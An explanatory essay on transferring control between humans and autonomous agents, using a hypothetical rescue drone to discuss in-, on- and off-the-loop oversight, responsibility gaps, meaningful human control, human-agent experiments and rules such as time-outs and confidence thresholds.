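# Transferring control from humans to autonomous agents: the strategies, and who is accountable when the agent acts alone

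## What it means to transfer control and to be accountable

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. People now share work with agents such as drones that search for survivors, cars that drive themselves along stretches of road, weapons that pick out targets, and software assistants that rearrange meetings. When people and an agent carry out a mission together, each makes some of the decisions, and a decision can pass from one to the other during the mission. Engineers study how to arrange these transfers so that the mission succeeds. Philosophers and lawyers study who is accountable for the result, which is hardest to say when the agent acted and no human could have stopped it.

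In a hypothetical case, a rescue service sends a search drone over a flooded valley. The drone carries a thermal camera and one life raft. The camera picks up a heat trace that may be a person, a calf or the warm engine of a drifting car. A remote operator judges such traces better than the drone's software does, but the radio relay delays the operator's answers. A person may drown while the drone waits, but if it drops the raft beside a calf, it will have none left for the next person it finds.

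Two other people are involved before take-off. A planner writes the rules for who makes each decision, and an authoriser approves the mission under those rules. The drone's software learned to recognise people from example images before the flight and does not keep learning during it.

### Control over a decision

A party has control over a decision if its choice settles that decision. A transfer of control passes that authority, for one decision, from one party to another, and it can go in either direction. The drone may hand the raft decision to the operator, and under the rules, control may return to the drone if the operator doesn't respond. Adjustable autonomy is a design in which the share of decisions an agent makes for itself can change while it works.

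Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, formalized the idea. For each decision *d* there is a set *E* of parties able to make it, usually including the agent. The agent can give *d* to any member of *E*, with no general limit on how often or for how long. It can also change the timetable, with some penalty, for instance by telling colleagues that a meeting will start late, which gives whoever holds the decision more time. A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of these steps that specifies who gets the decision first, for how long, and who gets it next if no decision comes.

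In this model, the agent has no guarantee of when or how well the other party will respond. It may not even have evidence that the other party has noticed the handover. For example, a user may never open an emailed request. Control can therefore pass formally to someone who does not know they have it, and it is hard to hold a person accountable for a choice they did not know was theirs.

An agent acts alone when it decides and acts without human approval and no human could stop it in time. The drone acts alone if it drops the raft after its question goes unanswered. It also acts alone if the operator has sent a "no" that is still in the relay when the raft falls. Here, "decides" means only that the software selects one of several actions. Wood (2026) avoids the word where possible in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that such systems execute processes and don't make decisions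 in the proper sense.

Handing control to an agent does not hand over the duties that normally go with control. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. On their view, an organisation that talks of transferring its responsibility to a machine may be avoiding that responsibility.

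### In, on and off the loop

Discussions of human oversight usually describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. In Wood's military usage, a human in the loop takes part directly in the system's decisions. A human on the loop supervises a system that proceeds without human input, and can override it at any time. Nobody can guide or override an off-the-loop system after launch.

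Each position has drawbacks. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) note that a human in the loop can become a bottleneck and may lack the information to choose well. A human on the loop must keep up with both the system and its surroundings, and may trust the system too much or too little. People out of the loop (the paper's term for off the loop) lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. This arrangement still makes sense where humans react too slowly, as when a car overrides its driver to avoid a collision.

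These labels suit a system that makes one kind of decision, but the drone makes several, so no single label fits it. It may steer around power lines with nobody able to intervene, follow a search pattern that the operator can redirect, and hold the raft until the operator approves the drop. If the operator's answer is overdue and the rules then let the drone drop the raft, the decision to drop it moves from in the loop to off the loop mid-flight.

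In office software, too, an agent's authority can differ from one decision to another. Scerri and colleagues at the University of Southern California built a system that gave each researcher a software agent named Friday. It handled four decisions, including whether its user would reach a meeting on time and what to order for lunch, and the designers treated lunch more simply than the rest. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) describe a present-day assistant that may move a routine appointment unasked but should not cancel an important meeting. They argue that such an agent must work out when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, which is more than a choice between autonomy and approval. Authority can also differ between stages of one decision. The drone might detect and rank heat traces by itself but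 leave the release of the raft to a human.

The labels also don't show whether an operator can intervene in time. An operator with a working veto button is on the loop by definition, but the button may be worthless if its signal passes through a slow relay. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a human guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

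### Four meanings of "responsible"

After a bad outcome, people ask who is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on harm to civilians by military teams of people and machines, sorts these meanings into four questions: what caused the outcome, who is answerable for it, who is liable for it, and who had a duty to act. Many such lists, including the one by Porter and colleagues, go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

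Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, even if only one of many. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Someone can cause harm without deserving blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses what he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John caused the injury, but he does not deserve blame unless his mistake was his own fault.

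Moral responsibility is the kind that makes blame or praise fitting, and people can bear it even when no court holds them liable. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit, so only the driver was held criminally liable, despite what Porter and colleagues call well-documented engineering failures. They argue that people and institutions further up the chain often deserve at least as much blame as the operator nearest the harm.

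Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Methnani and colleagues divide it by who asks: courts, professional bodies, elected representatives, auditors or the public. It can fall on somebody who did nothing wrong. Suppose the drone wastes its raft and the head of the rescue service resigns. The successor must explain the flight to an inquiry and put matters right, despite having had no part in the flight.

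Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee negligently caused, even if the employer did nothing to cause it. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which applies their scheme to safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two claims are consistent if somebody must have caused the harm but a different party may have to pay for it.

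### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. Porter and colleagues say the control condition is met when the person could practically have chosen not to cause the outcome, for example because they were not under duress. The knowledge condition requires that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the relevant awareness into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Philosophers dispute whether awareness of the alternatives is necessary.

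Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance and may therefore be to blame for Mary's fall.

The drone's operator could fail to meet either condition. If the raft falls while the picture is still in the relay, the operator has no control over the drop. If the picture arrives in time but nobody has told the operator that silence counts as consent, the operator has some control but does not know how to use it. Blaming the operator would be unfair in both cases, even if the mission rules name the operator as the person in charge of the raft.

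### The responsibility gap

Everyone involved may fail one condition or the other. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will make this common. The argument starts with ordinary devices. A manufacturer transfers control of a device to the operator by setting out in a manual what it will do in normal use, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't explode in normal use.

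A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement, because its rules change with experience and no manual can list them. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross, relies on that memory, and drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on facts it gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control over the action to be fairly held responsible for it. Matthias calls this growing class of machine actions the responsibility gap.

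Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion from the ethics of war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned of the danger, and in any case a system that learns will make choices they did not foresee, so blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk, as commanders do when they fire artillery that may miss its target, but the more the weapon itself chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them and who are too immature to be held responsible. Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible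 for each death.

Both arguments depend on how independent the agent is. Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still analogous to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The flood drone's software stays the same throughout the flight, so the drone is closer to the artillery shell than to the aircraft in the example. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the planner's knowledge of the drone is limited even when the software does not change. As Matthias points out, nobody can look inside a neural network and read what it has learned. People can only infer it from tests.

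### Responsibility for earlier choices

The usual reply is to look at earlier choices. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but chose to drink knowing they would have to drive home. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility. The person doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility when the harm occurs, but met them at some suitable earlier time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* uses the word "tracing" for following responsibility back to that time. For an autonomous agent, the earlier choices are those people made when they designed and deployed it.

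Matthias and Sparrow both allow that people may still be responsible in some cases when a machine acts alone. Sparrow accepts that people who send a weapon into battle despite its acknowledged limits take on responsibility for what follows. Matthias describes a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor, and concedes in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

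Matthias also gives a simpler Mars example, in which the vehicle does not learn. A technician steers it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible. That seems right about the technician, but it is much less obvious about whoever decided to keep driving in a sandstorm, because the delay was expected. The drone's planner is in the same position, because the relay was slow before take-off and somebody chose how the drone would handle the delay.

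Wood develops the reply for weapons that nobody can recall. The people who deploy them choose the place, hours, range, payload and kinds of target. An anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer may be acceptable in open country but unacceptable near a building site, and a human makes that judgement in advance. Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", where people set the rules, and a "firing loop", where the machine executes them, and argues that what matters is control over the policy loop. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes a related term from the weapons debate, "boxed autonomy", for a system that a human confines to an operational box.

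But Wood assumes that the system does not learn while in use, and Matthias's main argument depends on such learning. Wood's reply is convincing for the drone and for other agents whose behaviour people can test and limit beforehand, but it does little to answer Matthias's argument about the Mars vehicle, which does learn.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the earlier person must have foreseen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require a belief that exactly the kind of event that occurred could result, while others require only a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. Suppose the planner expected the drone to waste a raft now and then, but a falling raft injures a swimmer. On the general view, the planner may well be to blame if it was clear that unsupervised drops could do harm. The strict view would excuse the planner, and it would excuse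 many other planners when missions are long and the environment changes.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a bolder remedy, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the robots do. This would at least give grieving relatives someone to question. It probably would not make blame fair, because agreeing to answer for an outcome doesn't give a person any more control over it.

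### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is an attempt to specify what people must put in place beforehand to prevent a gap in responsibility. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it meant that humans should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. United Nations negotiators now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as a later version of the same idea. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the concept a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions.

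Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts on which those reasons bear. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. One image classifier failed this test because it appeared to separate wolves from huskies but was responding to snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A drone trained mostly on images of people on rooftops could fail in the same way, doing well in tests and then flying past a swimmer. The reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow society's traffic rules even if its driver disagrees with them.

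Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which this knowledge is split. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. This leaves a gap even though nobody acts in bad faith. The same gap could easily arise in the rescue service if the planner knows how often the software mistakes calves for people but counts on the operator to answer in time, while the operator believes that the drone drops the raft only when it is certain. Influence over a system is also not enough to meet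 the condition. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that people can affect what a system does without being aware of it, and asks how suitable a pedestrian at a zebra crossing is for a major role in the chain of control.

Wood would keep the link to a responsible human and drop the tracking requirement. A thermostat responds to nobody's moral reasons, but its owner still controls it. If the owner forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, and the colleague falls ill in a cold room, the owner has used that control badly. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, but is grossly negligent. The two sides disagree somewhat less than these examples suggest, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can track bad reasons. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon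 that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage, which meets both conditions and makes the commander culpable.

The two positions differ mainly over hidden faults. Suppose the authoriser studied sound test results, understood the drone as well as anyone could, and signed. The drone then passes over a swimmer because of the rooftop pattern, which no test had revealed. Tracing leads to the authoriser, who should explain the flight. But the drone was not responding to the authoriser's reasons for sending it, and the authoriser could not reasonably have foreseen the fault. Porter and colleagues would also ask whether the authoriser fell short of a duty or a standard of care before calling blame deserved. Tracing can thus settle who is accountable while leaving moral responsibility open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracing mainly to ensure that somebody along the chain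 is able and motivated to prevent the harm, rather than to find a culprit. Here, that person would ask before take-off how the software handles a swimmer.

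## Choosing which decisions the agent may make alone

No single degree of autonomy suits everything the flood drone does, so the planner has to split the mission into separate decisions and choose a degree for each.

### Splitting the mission into decisions

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave engineers a standard way to choose which decisions an agent may make alone. They sort a system's functions into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each type to a different level. The scale for choosing an action has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out the action it suggests if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything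 and ignores the human.

For the raft, gathering information means pointing the thermal camera, and analysis means estimating whether a heat trace is a person. The choice is whether to drop the raft there, and the action is releasing it. Even if the planner automates everything except the choice, an automated early stage can determine the choice before the operator sees it. If the drone discards every trace its software scores as a calf, the operator sees only the rest. The drone has then decided alone that nobody at the discarded spots gets a raft, even though the rules reserve raft decisions for the operator.

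Some necessary work falls outside the four types. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2020), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues point out that someone must notice when a situation is morally sensitive, which they call moral supervision, and brief whoever takes over. Suppose the drone finds two traces a kilometre apart, both probably people. The choice is now between two lives, and the plan should specify who is responsible for noticing that.

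Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judge a proposed level of automation mainly by its effects on the human's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The effects on the human are hard to predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four types are probably more useful for finding the decisions in a mission than for predicting how an operator will handle them.

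### Four tests for each decision

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether it can be reversed. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on software agents that choose things for people, would let an agent buy a $6 pack of batteries alone but would keep human oversight for buying a home. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to obey, but the same instruction may not justify deleting it permanently. If a drone carries only one raft, dropping it is irreversible, but waiting can be too, so the drone's planner can't treat inaction as the safe choice.

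A decision has moral weight when it affects people's welfare, rights or values. This is a separate test from reversibility, since permanently deleting a thumbnail is irreversible but harms nobody. In one of van der Waa and colleagues' examples, a surveillance drone could profile a person in a public space by classifying their appearance and movements. Profiling invades that person's privacy, but failing to profile them may put others in danger.

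The planner must also compare the agent's judgment with the human's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating can make sense even when the agent's values differ from the person's, provided that its greater competence outweighs the difference. The person has to weigh competence against values while uncertain about both. A drone that identifies people very accurately but holds back its raft too often could do worse than a less accurate drone with better priorities. The comparison also depends on the conditions of the flight, because the operator's usual advantage over the software may disappear when the picture is blurred and out of date. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that some outcomes take a lot of effort to check. If nobody visits the spots where the drone discarded a trace, the rescue service will not learn how many of those traces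 were people.

The last test is whether a human can make the decision at all. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives four reasons why real-time control may fail. The communication link may be poor, as happens underground or under enemy jamming. The mission may require radio silence. Events may move too fast for a person to respond, or there may be too many machines for the available people to direct.

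Sending every decision to a human instead of applying these tests is not safe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats human approval as a control channel that can itself fail, because people get used to requests, misunderstand the risk, or approve whatever the agent confidently recommends. Each unnecessary question makes the drone's operator more likely to answer the important one carelessly.

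For the flood drone, the tests might give these results:

| Decision | Reversible? | Moral weight | Better judge | Human reachable in time? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around a power line | No, if it hits the line | Low | Drone | No | Drone alone |
| Change the search pattern | Mostly, but lost time is gone | Moderate | Operator | Usually | Drone, unless the operator redirects it |
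| Discard a heat trace | Only if the drone records the place | High | Operator | Sometimes | Drone ranks traces, operator can see all of them |
| Drop the raft | No | High | Operator | Uncertain | Operator first, then a rule set before take-off |

The raft is the hard case because the tests conflict. The first three favour leaving the decision to the operator, but the operator may be out of reach. The planner can forbid the drone to drop the raft without approval, give it instructions in advance, or leave the raft off this flight.

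### Four ways to share the decisions

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and their colleagues describe such arrangements as team design patterns, reusable templates that set out who does what, what the arrangement requires and where it tends to fail.

In the simplest pattern, the agent advises and the human makes every decision. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, warn that this does not reduce the human's workload, that the advice may bias people without their noticing, and that people may ignore explanations under time pressure. They tried the pattern with seven health professionals in a simulation of triage, where patients are sorted by the care they will get. Many of the professionals took advice that contradicted their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably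 know best", although the advice came from the answers of ten non-experts.

The human and the agent can instead divide the cases. This saves time, but one party's choices may limit the other's. In the same simulation, the agent could fill an intensive-care bed that the human wanted for someone else. Five of the professionals struggled to keep an overview and felt they had to monitor the agent's patients as well as their own. The same problem would arise if the flood drone handled one side of the valley alone, because a raft dropped there is no longer available to the operator on the other side.

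When nobody will be reachable, the human can instruct the agent beforehand and let it act alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that this counts as meaningful human control only if the person correctly anticipates the situations the agent will meet. In their example, a drone photographs a village along a route chosen to avoid sacred buildings. If it meets a funeral procession, which its instructions don't cover, the human may have lost control. Limiting how far ahead the person must foresee can reduce this risk. The Harpy, for example, is a weapon that searches for a radar with a specified signature and attacks it without further human input. It searches for at most two hours, and its designers did not intend it for cities.

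A person can also give the agent a goal instead of a list of actions. The agent is then freer to deal with surprises, but the person must understand how it turns the goal into actions. It is easier to foresee what the agent will do when told "Drop the raft if the software is at least 90 per cent sure" than when told "save as many people as possible". Van Diggelen and colleagues add that less direct control gives the controller more opportunity to evade responsibility.

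In the remaining pattern, the agent handles routine cases and passes on those it rates as morally sensitive, so the human is free to do other work until called. Van der Waa and colleagues (2020) note that the handover may take too long and that the agent's briefing may bias the human. A more basic weakness is that the human may never hear of a sensitive case that the agent has rated as routine. Having the human watch for sensitive cases avoids relying on the agent's rating, but an overloaded or drowsy operator will miss some too. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that the operator may then become an "ethical scapegoat".

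Current AI agents are unreliable at choosing when to ask. Pochampally tested ten language models on short scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be because the tool test did not show the proposed action, so a model could have chosen a milder one. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, their balanced accuracy was at least 97.3%. A planner who uses this pattern should therefore define the sensitive cases in advance where possible, rather than rely on the agent to recognise them.

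### The triage experiment

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three designs (advising, dividing and instructing beforehand) in a later version of the triage simulation. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a doctor during a pandemic, with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment. Each participant sorted 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each design, in random order.

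After the solo round, participants said whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority, and the researchers built these answers into each person's agent. The agent started with a score of 1 to 3 for the severity of the symptoms, then added or subtracted up to 1 point for fitness and the four social factors. A total of 3 or more meant intensive care, 2 to 3 meant a ward bed, and anything lower meant home treatment. In one example, the participant favours patients who are older, female, married or in a caring profession. A single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the agent assigns him home treatment. When the participant and agent divided the patients between them, the agent returned close calls to the participant and flagged patients whose preferred bed was not available.

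The researchers measured three kinds of control:

- Subjective control was how far participants felt in control and how content they were afterwards with a sample of the decisions.
- Normative control was the share of decisions that followed the triage guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience.
- Moral control was how well the decisions matched the participant's stated values, from −1 for a conflict to +1 for a match.

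Participants followed the guidelines in 54% of decisions, partly because there were too few beds to follow them every time. Compliance was highest when human and agent divided the patients, and next highest when the agent advised. When the agent decided alone, compliance did not differ significantly from when participants worked without it. More simulated patients also survived when human and agent divided the patients or the agent advised. All participants worked without the agent first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over that round.

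The agent's poor result when acting alone may be due more to its design than to the lack of human involvement. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants looked ahead, for instance by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse. The agent's formula didn't account for future patients. The nurse also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so the experiment can't show how much looking ahead helped.

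Participants did not report significantly different levels of control across the designs, even when the agent made every decision. They liked that design least and found it least believable. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest difference in felt control, but an operator's feeling of control is still weak evidence of actual control.

The measure of moral control failed, with average scores that ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and overall did not differ from zero. Even the agent acting alone, which used the participant's own answers, scored −0.14. The researchers concluded that simply asking people how much marital status or age should count did not make them reflect deeply enough. This is a problem for instructing an agent beforehand, because the agent can follow a person's questionnaire answers exactly and still not act on values the person would defend.

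Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone than in any other round. Moral load is the effort of considering and applying moral principles, which the researchers measured with statements about, for example, having made choices one would be reluctant to make in real life. A lower load could be a relief or a sign of detachment, and the earlier interviews by van der Waa and colleagues suggest detachment. The seven health professionals they interviewed did not feel responsible for what the agent did alone, although it was following values they had given it. People who set an agent's instructions may still have to answer for the result, so they should not take feeling at ease as evidence that the instructions are good.

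### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested the pattern in which the agent passes on sensitive cases. They first needed a way for the agent to estimate moral sensitivity. With the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, they identified important features of four decisions, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue someone. They then asked 54 people to rate how morally sensitive different versions of these decisions were, and fitted a formula for each decision to the resulting 1,153 data points. For the rescue decision, the formula was:

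M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

*M* is the predicted sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6, and *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 50 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, the score is 6.47 − 2.50 = 3.97. With 20 minutes left, the score rises to 5.47.

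The raters also said how comfortable they would be with an agent making each decision. On average, they became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers built one agent that handed the human any decision above 3.5 and a more autonomous one that handed over only those above 5.0. In the rescue example with 50 minutes left, the first agent would hand the decision to the human and the second would make it alone. With 20 minutes left, both would hand it over. Participants could always take a decision back or return one to the agent.

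Each of the experiment's 72 participants worked with both agents. The researchers split them into three groups by the explanation they saw when an agent assigned a decision. One group saw how much each feature contributed to the sensitivity score, another saw the possible consequences of each option, and the third got no additional information.

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, rating it as more ethical and sincere but not more capable. They also overrode its assignments less often. A combined score for meaningful human control, equal to the lowest of several component scores, averaged 50.6% with the less autonomous agent and 46.9% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The agent's autonomy had no measurable effect on the share of victims rescued.

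Participants who saw possible consequences took decisions back more often than the other groups. With the more autonomous agent, they did so more often as the sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other groups showed no such trend. For the flood drone, this suggests that a message such as "if I drop the raft here, I will have none for the trace downstream" may prompt the operator to step in more than a confidence score would.

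Most worryingly, participants took back, on average, only 27% of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous agent kept for itself. By the researchers' standard, they should have taken these back. Some may have disagreed with the standard, which was based on other people's comfort rather than any measure of harm. In interviews, those who did not intervene mostly said they trusted the agent. An operator's power to override may therefore do little to correct a badly chosen threshold.

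Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more agent autonomy, but participants' stated preferences support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. One agent gave humans about 71% of the decisions and the other about 19%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent and 11 preferred the more autonomous one.

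### From simulations to real missions

Small simulations are good for comparing designs. In both experiments the same people worked under several designs, so differences between individuals are less likely to explain the results. Simulations can also reveal weaknesses cheaply and safely. Participants in the firefighting task had just completed a tutorial and had to concentrate for only about 15 minutes, yet they left most of the sensitive decisions with the agent. A tired operator in a real rescue service may well do the same.

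The percentages do not carry over to other settings, however. The firefighting participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and nearly all were under 35. The triage participants were new to triage, and experienced staff might have controlled the agent better. Both simulations supplied a steady stream of decisions, whereas a drone operator might watch an empty valley for hours before a relevant trace appears. Because the results also depend on the particular agents, which followed simple formulas, they cannot establish that one pattern is best in general.

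Simulations are least informative about accountability. Participants could say how responsible they felt, but nobody died and no inquiry followed. People might check an agent more carefully if they expected to explain its decisions to a bereaved family, or they might leave more decisions to it so that they had less to explain. A planner cannot learn from either experiment which is more likely.

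## Choosing the rule that moves control, and who answers under each rule

The flood drone's operator gets the first chance to make the raft decision, but the planner still needs a rule for when the operator is absent, slow or wrong. The options range from never moving control during the flight to letting the agent take control from a human.

The rules differ in what triggers a transfer and who chose the trigger, and both affect who answers afterwards. Someone who could have stopped the agent and knew that it might act alone had some control over the outcome and some of the relevant knowledge. An inquiry can fairly expect an explanation from anyone who had both, whether during the flight or while setting it up. Engineers who propose such rules rarely say who answers under them, so most of the attributions below are inferences from the control and knowledge conditions. The table after the rules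 marks which ones are inferred.

### Fixed allocation and handing over at will

Under a fixed allocation, control never moves during the mission. The planner might reserve the raft decision for the operator, so that the drone carries the raft home if the relay fails. Or the planner might let the drone make the decision alone. In that case, by Wood's argument about weapons that nobody can recall, the people who set the policy answer for what the drone does under it.

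Fixed rules are easy to explain afterwards, but a planner may need many of them. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) discuss a design in which the operator writes every permission and restriction, such as a rule that the agent must ask where to land in a medical emergency. They object that the operator has to write too many rules, that these may conflict, and that the agent cannot adapt by itself. If two rules conflict in flight, it seems that whoever approved them together should answer for the result, rather than whoever wrote either one.

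A human can instead hand over control and take it back whenever they choose. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) calls this human initiative. Operators in the study could steer a robot with a joypad or click on a map and let it drive itself. In navigation tests inspired by disaster response, switching between modes worked better than using a single mode, such as steering by hand, throughout. Operators switched when performance dropped or the situation called for it, but they also tended to return to the mode they preferred.

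An operator who hands the raft decision to the drone because they like the automation is accountable for that choice, provided they knew what the drone might do. Methnani and colleagues point out that the operator needs the relevant information to decide on a change of autonomy. If the screen never showed that the drone could now drop the raft unprompted, the interface's designers share accountability.

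Taking control back also depends on the designers. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 software agent systems and distinguishes interruption, where the user halts the agent, from takeover, where the user does the work directly. For both, designers must choose what happens to an action already under way. The agent may stop at once, finish the current step or undo it, although some actions, such as dropping a raft, cannot be undone.

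### Time-outs

A time-out moves control when a party has not decided by a set time, and much depends on what happens then. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that analysed the email its user was reading and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. If the user did not reply, LookOut treated the offer as declined, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want the service.

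For the raft, the planner may decide that silence means yes, which is level 6 on the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues. An operator who saw the picture, knew the rule and let the time run out is accountable for that silence, but an operator whose picture was still in the relay is not. In both cases the planner is accountable for the length of the wait and the meaning of silence, having chosen both before take-off knowing that the relay was slow. The planner would still be accountable if silence meant no, since a person may drown while the drone holds its raft.

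### Thresholds and expected value

The agent can also decide when to ask, by referring a case to the human once its uncertainty or the possible harm passes a threshold. Verhagen and colleagues built firefighting agents that did this with a score for moral sensitivity. If a drone with such a rule mistakes a calf for a person with 95% confidence, it drops the raft without asking the operator.

The operator can answer only for the questions the drone sends. The person who chose the threshold answers for the cases it doesn't ask about, along with whoever vouched for its confidence estimates. Mirsky and colleagues note that expressing confidence differs from being able to tell correct judgments from mistakes. A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the drone reports the same confidence for calves as for people.

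Horvitz showed how to derive a threshold from the value of each outcome. Suppose the planner scores outcomes from 0 to 1. A person who gets the raft scores 1 and a person who does not scores 0. A calf that gets the raft scores 0.4, because the raft is gone, and a calf that does not scores 0.9. Write *b* for the benefit of a needed drop, here 1 − 0 = 1, and *c* for the loss from a needless one, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Dropping the raft has the higher expected value when the probability that the trace is a person exceeds

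p\* = c / (c + b) = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

The drone can also ask before acting. Suppose asking scores 0.8 if the trace is a person, because of the delay, and 0.85 if it is a calf. If the drone chooses the option with the highest expected value, it ignores the trace when the chance that it is a person is below about 6%, asks when the chance is between 6% and 69%, and drops the raft without asking when the chance is above 69%.

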